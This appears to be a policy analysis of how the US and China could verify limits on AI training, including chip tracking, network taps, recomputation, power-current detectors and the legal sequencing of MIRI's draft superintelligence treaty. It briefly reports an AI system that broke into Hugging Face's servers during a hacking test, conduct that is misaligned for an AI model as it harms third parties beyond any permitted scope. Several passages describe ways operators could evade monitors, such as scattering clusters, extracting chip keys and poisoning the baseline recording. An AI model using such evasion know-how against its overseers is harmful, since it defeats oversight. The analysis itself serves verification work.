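| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | Nearly ten months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | About eight years |
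| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | About eighty years |

The last column is a rough estimate, assuming the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. On these figures, a company that trained a 10^26 FLOP model at a single site within a year would need a data centre just large enough for satellites to find. It could avoid detection by spreading the run over ten sites of 1,000 chips each. Harack and colleagues plan on the assumption that companies will be able to train across small, scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Better algorithms also weaken satellite detection. If a dangerous model one day needed only 10^24 FLOP, a hundred chips in a container could train it in under ten months.

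The 10 MW limit comes from a single piece of open research, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit also applies only if nobody is hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A government might put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, whose own power use and heat would mask theirs. Infrared images can help show that a known site is running, but not what it is computing.

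Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But utilities hold these records, so a foreign government would need their help or a spy to get them. Many innocent sites have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

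Sales records better indicate how many chips could be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would reduce the number of chips unaccounted for to about a million, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is still high, since a million H100s working together could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three days. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

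Researchers could collect much of this evidence in one place. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database where the IAEA collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, tagged by country and facility for analysts to check. Krawec rates a public version for AI as highly feasible because it would need no government's or company's consent, though its coverage would be incomplete. Secret intelligence can fill some of the gaps, but third parties have trouble checking it (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). An American official who accused China of a hidden training run might be unable to show other governments the evidence without exposing its source.

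Outside evidence is most valuable early in the period between signing an AI agreement and passing national laws. Governments that keep good records of chip sales from the day they sign can at least compare them with the other side's baseline declaration when it arrives.

### Going inside with the company's consent

A company can usually show its own equipment to anyone it likes without a new law, and it can later withdraw that access. Contracts with customers, export controls or secrecy rules may limit what foreign visitors see.

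The simplest check inside a facility is to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors do this and install cameras to show that no chips leave. They think this could start immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A count also doesn't show what the chips are doing.

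Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be no more than about 400 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this check as novel but not invasive. The check's weak point is the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 update of Scher and Thiergart's findings, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a present-day chip. Another machine could then use the key to answer the server while the real chip worked somewhere else.

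A more ambitious version, called attestation, has the chip sign a record of the software it has run. Baker and colleagues think such built-in features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. They also list unsolved technical problems, including how to trust the chip's maker, and expect some older chips would need replacing.

Evaluators can learn things that no device measures, such as whether a company's staff took a warning seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each leading laboratory. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the evaluator would have an employee's access to training as it happened and would test whether a model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. The evaluator could still miss a project that the company kept from most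 of its employees.

Auditors could also use a common scale of assurance levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one, and recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The fourth and highest level includes short-notice inspections and monitoring designed to detect active deception, which is close to what a treaty between rivals would require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the scale's designers as saying that the highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

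Using foreign evaluators would be harder still, because a company would not want to give them its model weights. The legal website Lawfare describes techniques that let one side run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data. These techniques can keep a test secret, but they don't ensure that the test is good. MIRI judges that in 2026 AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

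Even companies in the same country may find it hard to agree. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models.

### Network taps and recomputation, step by step

Recomputation checks a company's account of its work by repeating part of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, sets out how two rival states could do this without trusting each other's chips. For a company that runs AI models for customers, it would work roughly like this:

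1. Engineers seal off a group of AI servers so that all data entering or leaving passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the company the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
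4. The company stores the original data and keeps a log of what each stretch of traffic contained.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the company to produce the data behind them.
6. The company loads the data into a sealed computing room on its own premises, where each side has a computer that it trusts. Both computers check that the data match the hashes.
7. Each computer repeats the logged work and compares the result with the recorded output. It also checks the work against the agreement's rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
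8. If the two computers agree, the verifier receives a short verdict. The customers' data and the model weights stay in the building.

If the company cannot produce the data, it fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different result, or the two computers produce different results, the parties have to investigate, because a hardware fault can look like cheating. The draft does not specify an investigation procedure. Governments could negotiate one before any legislature acts, preferably before the first false alarm.

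Checking a random sample is enough to catch widespread misreporting. If a company has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. But if only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance.

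Cankaya and colleagues aim to make it infeasible to get the results of secret training out through the tapped cables at the edge of a data centre, though the taps would not stop the training itself. The company could run the secretly trained model on the same servers, but then its answers to customers would not match the recomputed ones. Guards and searches would have to stop an employee from carrying the model out on a disk. To check declared training as well as the use of finished models, inspectors would need to enclose the whole training cluster or tap its much busier internal networks.

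The working draft requires equipment that fits existing data centres and ideally costs less than 1% of the price of the hardware it monitors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that building a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Operating costs could be higher. To repeat a computation exactly, a company has to control details such as the order in which its chips add numbers, because tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer. A reader who commented on a draft of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objected that requiring this for every training run would be a "nightmare" and would slow down permitted work as much as forbidden work. Companies would then have a reason to move serious projects to unmonitored hardware. The draft cites Verde, a system that has produced identical results on several types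 of Nvidia chip, but Verde does this partly by using a slower number format than AI companies usually choose. The objection is weaker for running finished models, where verifiers need to repeat only a small sample.

### What the 2026 pilots have shown

Amodo, a British hardware firm, is one of two companies trying to turn these designs into working systems. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

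The startup Lucid Computing is running an adversarial testbed on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. The cluster belongs to a government-funded institute and carries live workloads, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The institute's own experts attack the system, and Lucid does not see their test plan in advance. The parties agree on the rules for publication before testing starts, and the red team will publish negative findings too, according to Amodo's account. That makes the testbed more credible than a company's demonstration of its own product. Lucid Computing also offers researchers free access to a single cabinet in a Californian data centre, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain AI chips.

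Neither company's account includes results from a complete system. The most informative measurements come from a smaller experiment on one H200 chip that Amodo hosted. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the chip's power cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a program to recognize permitted work, which was either answering prompts or sitting idle, and to flag anything else. Kimpson then disguised forbidden training in five ways, for example by alternating it with permitted work.

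The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between permitted tasks, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier studies that Kimpson cites used programs trained on examples of forbidden work. Those programs did well overall, but their detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises that were not in the examples. In one of the studies, a second test brought the rate back up to at least 98%.

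These are promising figures for a cheap sensor, but the model was tiny by current standards and ran on a single chip. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day, so they would need a way to combine the readings. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and then adjusts the disguise.

The method's most serious weakness concerns the first visit, when inspectors record what permitted work looks like. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the less than half an hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the program miss one type of hidden training completely. The program raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught openly run training, so a test with open training did not reveal the problem. A company that secretly ran a short training job during a voluntary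 visit could therefore hide this type of training for as long as inspectors relied on that recording. Inspectors should control what runs on the chips during that visit, or repeat the recording once a law gives them firmer access.

### Powers that already exist

The European Commission has the strongest existing powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any model on the EU market, so the Commission could evaluate an American or Chinese model without a new law in either country, but they do not let it enter a data centre in the United States.

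Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model before release, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The dispute affects incidents like one in the summer of 2026, when a system using OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the system's hacking abilities. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If the exclusion is read broadly, the Commission would have no say over such tests. But the Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain training threshold, which can happen well before release, and this supports a narrower reading. A treaty that limits training runs would need either the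 narrower reading or an amendment to the Act.

China's binding rules also apply mainly to AI offered to the public and largely exclude models that a company keeps for its own use. According to The Indian Express, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. A newer government-backed framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape from tests, but it is only guidance.

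Chinese officials can go further than the written rules. The government has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*.

Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* reports that US federal bills to make AI companies report safety incidents have stalled. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, but a draft gives regulators no powers. California has passed an incident-reporting law, and New York has since done the same.

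Export control is the main exception. The Commerce Department already licenses sales of advanced chips to many countries and could require location checks as a condition of those licenses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using such checks as a trial for future AI agreements. But the checks would only cover American chips abroad, and China would also want information about chips in the United States.

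Even a regulator that finds something may not be free to tell another government.

| Authority | What it can examine | May it share findings with a foreign state? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, with regulators in countries that have a confidentiality arrangement with it |
| Chinese regulators | Training data and algorithms behind public services | Not routinely; officials must protect state and trade secrets, and companies need approval to give stored data to foreign law enforcement |
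| US federal agencies | Exported chips; models that companies submit voluntarily | Only with legal authority if the findings contain trade secrets |
| California | Incident reports from large developers | Not expressly; the law names the federal government and state bodies as recipients |

Companies could remove part of this obstacle by consenting to disclosure, since much of the confidentiality protects their own secrets, though their consent would not cover state secrets. Governments could ask companies to agree in advance to let a regulator share a short list of facts, such as the number of chips at a site or whether a training run exceeded a limit.

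### What only a new law can provide

Voluntary monitoring covers only the chips that companies choose to enrol. A company planning a forbidden run would leave some out, so an agreement eventually needs compulsory inspection. The law requiring it would have to let officials enter declared sites and install equipment there, with a warrant procedure like the one for American chemical plants. It would also need a procedure for searching undeclared sites.

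With a compulsory chip register, inspectors would know where to go. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include chip tracking in their draft treaty on superintelligence. Tracking is practical because so few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. Officials could record each new chip as it left the factory, but the millions already sold would be harder to find because they have passed to many owners.

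Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the power to demand them. Governments can still list their own chips today and invite companies to do the same. A later law could then require everyone to declare all the chips they had held or sold since the agreement was signed. Without this backdated requirement, companies could buy chips and hide them before the law passed.

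Whistleblowing seems to need the least preparation, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists protection for whistleblowers among its main mechanisms. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and have good precedents, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Legal protection is the harder problem before national laws pass. American law protects an employee who confidentially reveals a trade secret to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not list international inspectorates. A training run that exceeds an internationally agreed limit also breaks no American law until Congress enacts that limit, so an engineer who reported it even to a federal official might not be protected.

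California's law is somewhat broader because it also covers certain catastrophic dangers, but it too protects reports to American authorities and within the company. A statute for an AI agreement would have to name the international body as a permitted recipient of reports and cover breaches of the agreement. Legislators could pass those two provisions separately, well before they settled the details of inspections.

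### What four reports consider ready

Four reports compare the methods as a group. The newest, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), was written by a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers. It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Audits and embedded evaluators fit most naturally under oversight, recomputation under proof, and taps and chip features under infrastructure, though a full system would combine the approaches.

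| Report | Ready now, or nearly | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources; sharing chips or knowledge of risks, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Rules on data-centre computing, after about five years of serious effort; rules on AI weapons stay hard to verify |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Chip features, network taps and power sensors, which a determined state could evade today |
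| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Most other methods, for years; one kind of secure monitor attached to chips, for under two years |
| Shih and colleagues | Depends on the method | Practical arrangements acceptable to both countries, after more research, testing and talks with officials and industry |

The reports broadly agree that states can rely on people for verification now and on devices later. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the reports come from the same small field. Miles Brundage is an author of both the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues and the six-layer report by Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report as well as his own.

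They also focus mainly on whether a method works, and less on who has the legal right to use it. The methods closest to ready are not the ones easiest to get permission for. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which favours starting with inspections. But companies are most likely to refuse foreign inspectors in their data centres, and legislatures would be slowest to require them. A tap that released only hashes would reveal much less, so companies might accept it sooner, but it is further from ready. Money spent on developing taps could therefore shorten the wait for access as well as improve the evidence.

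In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could identify a chip's work from its power use, but thought that temporary access to the operator's code might make it possible. Kimpson's experiment, which relied on recordings of known work on the same chip, gives that idea some support. But the Oxford report's five-year timeline assumes serious effort by governments, and a few racks of chips are a modest start. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

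Amodo points to a Cold War precedent for doing this together, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, using their own instruments. They were preparing to verify a treaty that limited the size of underground tests and had been awaiting ratification since 1974. Negotiators used the experience to write stricter verification rules, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The United States and China could try something similar with one rack of government-owned chips in each country.

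## A draft superintelligence treaty: putting its stages and its laws in order

In November 2025 MIRI, an American research institute, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft of a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would sign its fifteen articles first, and other countries would join later. The treaty would control chips, training runs and research, which are mostly in private hands, so it would need far more national law than the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The draft contains little about where that law would come from and nothing about when it would be passed.

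### What the draft would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could do that, so the draft limits computation instead.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
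| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only with listed techniques |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Holding a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

These limits are tight. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the computation the ban would allow. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models of any size, and a new technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

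The draft also restricts research that would make training cheaper, spread it over many sites or produce more efficient chips. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. If it called a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, but the consensus rule would let a member veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not let a party refuse.

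### Six stages and no legislature

An appendix sketches how governments might get to the treaty and beyond it. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres each year and give notice of large training runs.
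3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They put the treaty into effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the pause to work on safety, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

The planned US–China incident channel resembles a step in the second stage. No stage has a date or mentions a legislature. But between the third and fourth stages, governments would have to move from testing methods with willing companies to controlling unwilling ones, which requires a statute in most countries.

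### The case for the treaty and the objections

Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments regulate nuclear power to guard against far smaller risks. Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they want cautious limits that apply in advance. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people run it, which is more intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

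Much of this depends on the 10% risk estimate. A government that put the risk at one in ten thousand would have little reason to accept the treaty's burdens. The argument about timing depends less on the estimate, because even a government that is unsure whether it will want limits later has reason to find out where the chips are before there are many more of them.

Scher and colleagues concede that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. The draft treaty would last indefinitely, and its articles contain no test for when the restrictions should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would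 work out the conditions for safe development. Legislators might find a fixed period easier to vote for, as the EU's legislators did when they gave their tariff cuts an expiry date.

Another objection is surveillance, since officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place foreign auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That may justify some monitoring, but it doesn't limit what a government does with a list of its scientists. The draft's articles protect confidential information, but Scher and colleagues leave most other safeguards to each country. Anyone worried about abuse therefore has good reason to want national laws passed before the monitoring starts.

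Algorithmic progress may be the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI adds that newer data suggest a much faster fall. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits more capable models every year unless algorithmic research stops.

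*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check a research ban but deliberately leaves open which research it would cover. Inspectors might manage with a provisional list, but prosecutors could not, because American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids.

The draft is also becoming outdated. Its authors judged in August 2025 that people could do little to advance superintelligence just by running the models available then. AI companies now use models for a growing share of their own research, so the treaty would probably have to restrict some uses of finished models as well. Scher and colleagues expected that monitoring how models are used would get harder the longer governments waited.

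### The laws each article needs

Only Article IX mentions statutes. Under it, each party "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" to let a domestic agency punish banned research. Most of the other articles would need legislation too, at least in the United States.

| Article | Duty | Law the United States would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| I and IV | Stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training above the limit | A licensing act with penalties, and a duty to show inspectors code and data |
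| III | Pay "assessed contributions" | A budget vote |
| V | Find, register and consolidate chip clusters | A compulsory register, powers to enter sites and move chips, and compensation |
| VI | Allow chip sales only "as authorized and tracked" by the technical body | Existing export controls for foreign sales; a new act for domestic sales and production |
| VII | Accept "continuous on-site verification" | An inspection act with a warrant procedure, and a power to order chips switched off |
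| VIII and IX | Prevent banned research, including funding, teaching and publishing it | A precise definition, penalties and an agency to apply them |
| X | Protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and admit challenge inspectors | A whistleblower act that covers reports to the technical body, changes to immigration law, and very fast warrants |
| XI and XII | Answer complaints; impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force | Existing sanctions and visa laws for much of it; probably Congress's approval for major military action |
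| XIII | Let the technical body test new models | A duty on companies to submit them |
| XV | On withdrawal, give up or disable all chip clusters | A power to take private property, with compensation |

Scher and colleagues point to American precedents for some of these laws. Congress passed the 1998 act for the chemical weapons ban and amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol. The government can take private property for public purposes if it pays the owner. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone discovers it, even a private citizen. It is unsettled whether that rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would probably reopen the question.

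Some duties would be hard to write into American law. Under the 1998 act, inspectors need a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection that the owner opposes, and a judge may take longer than 24 hours to decide. The head of the technical body could change the training limits for 30 days without the Council's approval. Congress could define the offence as exceeding "the treaty's current limit", but a court might not let an international official redefine a crime. Senators would also notice that amendments take effect once the Council agrees, with no further vote in the Senate.

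China could probably impose many of the duties by administrative rule, though the treaty itself might still have to go to the Standing Committee.

### When the laws would have to exist

The draft gives parties 120 days from entry into force to register and consolidate their chip clusters, but it sets no date for enacting the statutes required by Article IX. The earlier wording on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It has no date for this either. No article covers signature, ratification or the conditions for entry into force. By default under the Vienna Convention, the treaty would take effect when both countries had consented to be bound, and every undated duty would begin that day.

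The draft's timetable for finding chips works only if the laws already exist. On Day 1, all owners must report clusters above the limit, and officials start monitoring those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Monitoring extends to clusters of 1,000 by Day 10 and 100 by Day 100. A government with no reporting law would miss the Day 1 deadline, and the chemical weapons case suggests that one with a just-passed law would probably miss it too. The timetable also allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although Article V gives parties only 120 days.

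Article XII would make a late law more dangerous under this treaty than under any of the earlier agreements. It lets a party act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. Under Article II, unauthorised training above the limits counts as such an attempt.

Suppose the treaty enters into force while Congress is still debating the licensing act. An American company then completes a training run just above 10^24 FLOP, which no American law forbids. China could cite the treaty as grounds for sabotaging the company's data centre. It would have to show that the sabotage was necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, try other measures first. The Council would review the action afterwards, but China has a veto on the Council. Drafters could remove most of this danger by delaying the treaty's entry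 into force until the national laws are in place.

### What a gap would cost

A rough calculation shows how much training could take place during a delay, assuming each H100 delivers 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about half its rated speed.

- Sixteen chips deliver 16 × 5 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. To reach 10^24 FLOP they need 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.
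- Ten thousand chips deliver 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second and need 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days.
- Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds. In that time the 10,000 chips could do about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, some 240 times the limit.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Total FLOP in 6 months | In 18 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^23 |
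| 100 | 7.6 months | 7.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.9 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

For comparison, MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train at twice the speed, because companies can use less precise numbers. At that speed, sixteen chips would reach the limit in two years, so even the smallest registered clusters would matter if a legislature took that long to pass a law.

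Cutting the delay from 18 months to six reduces the total by two-thirds, but a company with 10,000 chips could still complete almost 80 runs at the limit. A company with a large cluster could break the ban during any gap longer than a few days. A shorter delay makes the most difference for clusters of around 100 chips, which could not quite finish one such run in six months.

Clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most difficult case because they are too small for satellites to pick out reliably but could pass the limit in just over three weeks. Until a law requires owners to register, other governments would depend on sales records, spies and volunteers to find these clusters.

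Better algorithms make waiting for national laws riskier, since the research ban needs a law too. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls about fivefold in 18 months (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). A training run at the limit would then match the capability of one that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP at signature. To keep the same protection, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to drop from 16 chips to about three.

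The draft also gives companies a reason to train large models before the treaty enters into force, because it lets people keep using any model that already exists by then, whatever its size. A company that expected the ban in 18 months could spend that time training the biggest models it could afford and then keep using them. Moving the cut-off to the date of signature would remove much of that incentive, provided that companies believed the treaty would take effect.

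The leading companies in both countries could pause voluntarily while they wait for the laws, but the longer they wait, the faster one country might be able to catch up by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both stopped developing more capable AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. One country starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of pausing, it would need only 8.6 months, because it has more chips, and after two years only 5.7.

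The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and both countries have to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If a voluntary pause began at signature, 18 of those months would pass before the laws were in place. The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on payoffs that Gan assumes. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The draft would let the Council cap chip production, which could extend the period, but the cap would need a law as well.

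### A sequence with the laws before the ban

The sequence below combines designs from the chemical weapons, test ban, Iran and tariff cases with the US–China dialogue. It is an illustration that neither MIRI nor any government has proposed. Its deadlines are guesses, given in months from signature.

| Stage and deadline | What begins | Evidence required | If a legislature says no |
|---|---|---|---|
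| Executive promises, month 1 | Leaders bar their own agencies from training above 10^24 FLOP and open the incident channel | Published orders; a successful drill | No vote is needed; if a legislature overrides the order, the other side may drop its own |
| Baseline declarations, month 3 | Governments list their own chips and those of consenting companies, and store encrypted copies abroad | Counts that fit satellite images and sales records | Updates may stop, but the copies abroad remain |
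| Preparatory commission, month 6 | Staff write manuals, train inspectors and publish a checklist for national laws | Paid dues; a rehearsal at a mock data centre | A member that does not pay loses its vote after a year; the work continues |
| Provisional access, month 9 | Inspectors enter government sites and those of consenting companies | Unbroken records of chips and seals | Access continues for six months' notice, then ends for both sides |
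| Bills, month 12 | Each side lowers an agreed tariff when the other's bill clears its first formal vote or reading | A full text with inspection powers and a budget | The tariff goes back up |
| Laws and entry into force, month 18 | The training ban and private inspections start in both countries on the same day | The commission's finding that both laws meet the checklist | Neither law starts; one six-month extension is possible |
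| Irreversible steps, from month 30 | Governments destroy surplus chips, export small batches and share security techniques | A year of clean inspections; licences granted and refused | Further steps stop; nobody can undo the earlier ones |

The two laws would start together, under a clause like the "sunrise clause" that members of the European Parliament wanted in the tariff deal. Each legislature could then vote without fear that its own companies would have to stop while their rivals carried on. The treaty would enter into force only when the two laws did, so no company could break the treaty's limits merely because its legislature was late.

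Both laws would have to cover activity since the date of signature. Owners would declare every chip they had held or sold since then. A model trained above the limit after signature would not count as an existing model, so people could not lawfully run it once the ban began. This would make a last-minute training rush a poor investment, although developers would keep what they had learned from it.

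The commission would need more members than the draft's two-country Council, where neither country could outvote the other. The Netherlands and South Korea would be natural choices because their companies make essential chip-making machines and memory, respectively. If two-thirds of the members could approve a finding, neither the United States nor China could block it alone.

In the United States, one act of Congress could approve the agreement and create the domestic powers, though a ban that covered the armed forces might have to go to the Senate as a treaty. Eighteen months is optimistic for either route. If the governments signed in spring 2027, month 18 would fall in autumn 2028, shortly before that Congress ended and its unpassed bills lapsed.

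Under this sequence, private companies remain free to train for 18 months, which is an obvious weakness. Scher and colleagues would probably consider that too slow, given how quickly they expect dangerous models to arrive. But bringing the draft into force sooner would not avoid the delay, because a President still could not stop a private training run without legal authority, and the United States would also be in breach of the treaty.

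### One legislature passes its law and the other does not

Suppose that by month 18 China's Standing Committee has passed its law and the US Senate has blocked the American one.

If the two governments brought the draft into force first, Chinese companies would have to stop while American companies carried on. China could complain to the Executive Council, where the United States has a veto. It could also withdraw with 12 months' notice, but Article XV would then require it to remove or disable all its large chip clusters, even though it had kept its promise. China would more likely ignore the treaty or invoke Article XII.

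Finke suggests a four-month notice period so that a signatory could respond before an outsider caught up. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. This notice period would shorten the wait but not change what China had to give up.

The draft's methods for dealing with countries outside the treaty would not help much either. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services can hold back countries that refuse to join. That is plausible for a country that imports its chips, but it would hardly work against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

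Under the illustrative sequence, China would have passed its law but the law would not yet be in force, so Chinese companies would have lost nothing to their American rivals. Both sides would reverse their tariff cuts. The commission would then judge, from the bill's history, the budget and any interim orders, whether the President had really tried to get the bill passed. If so, the six-month extension would make sense.

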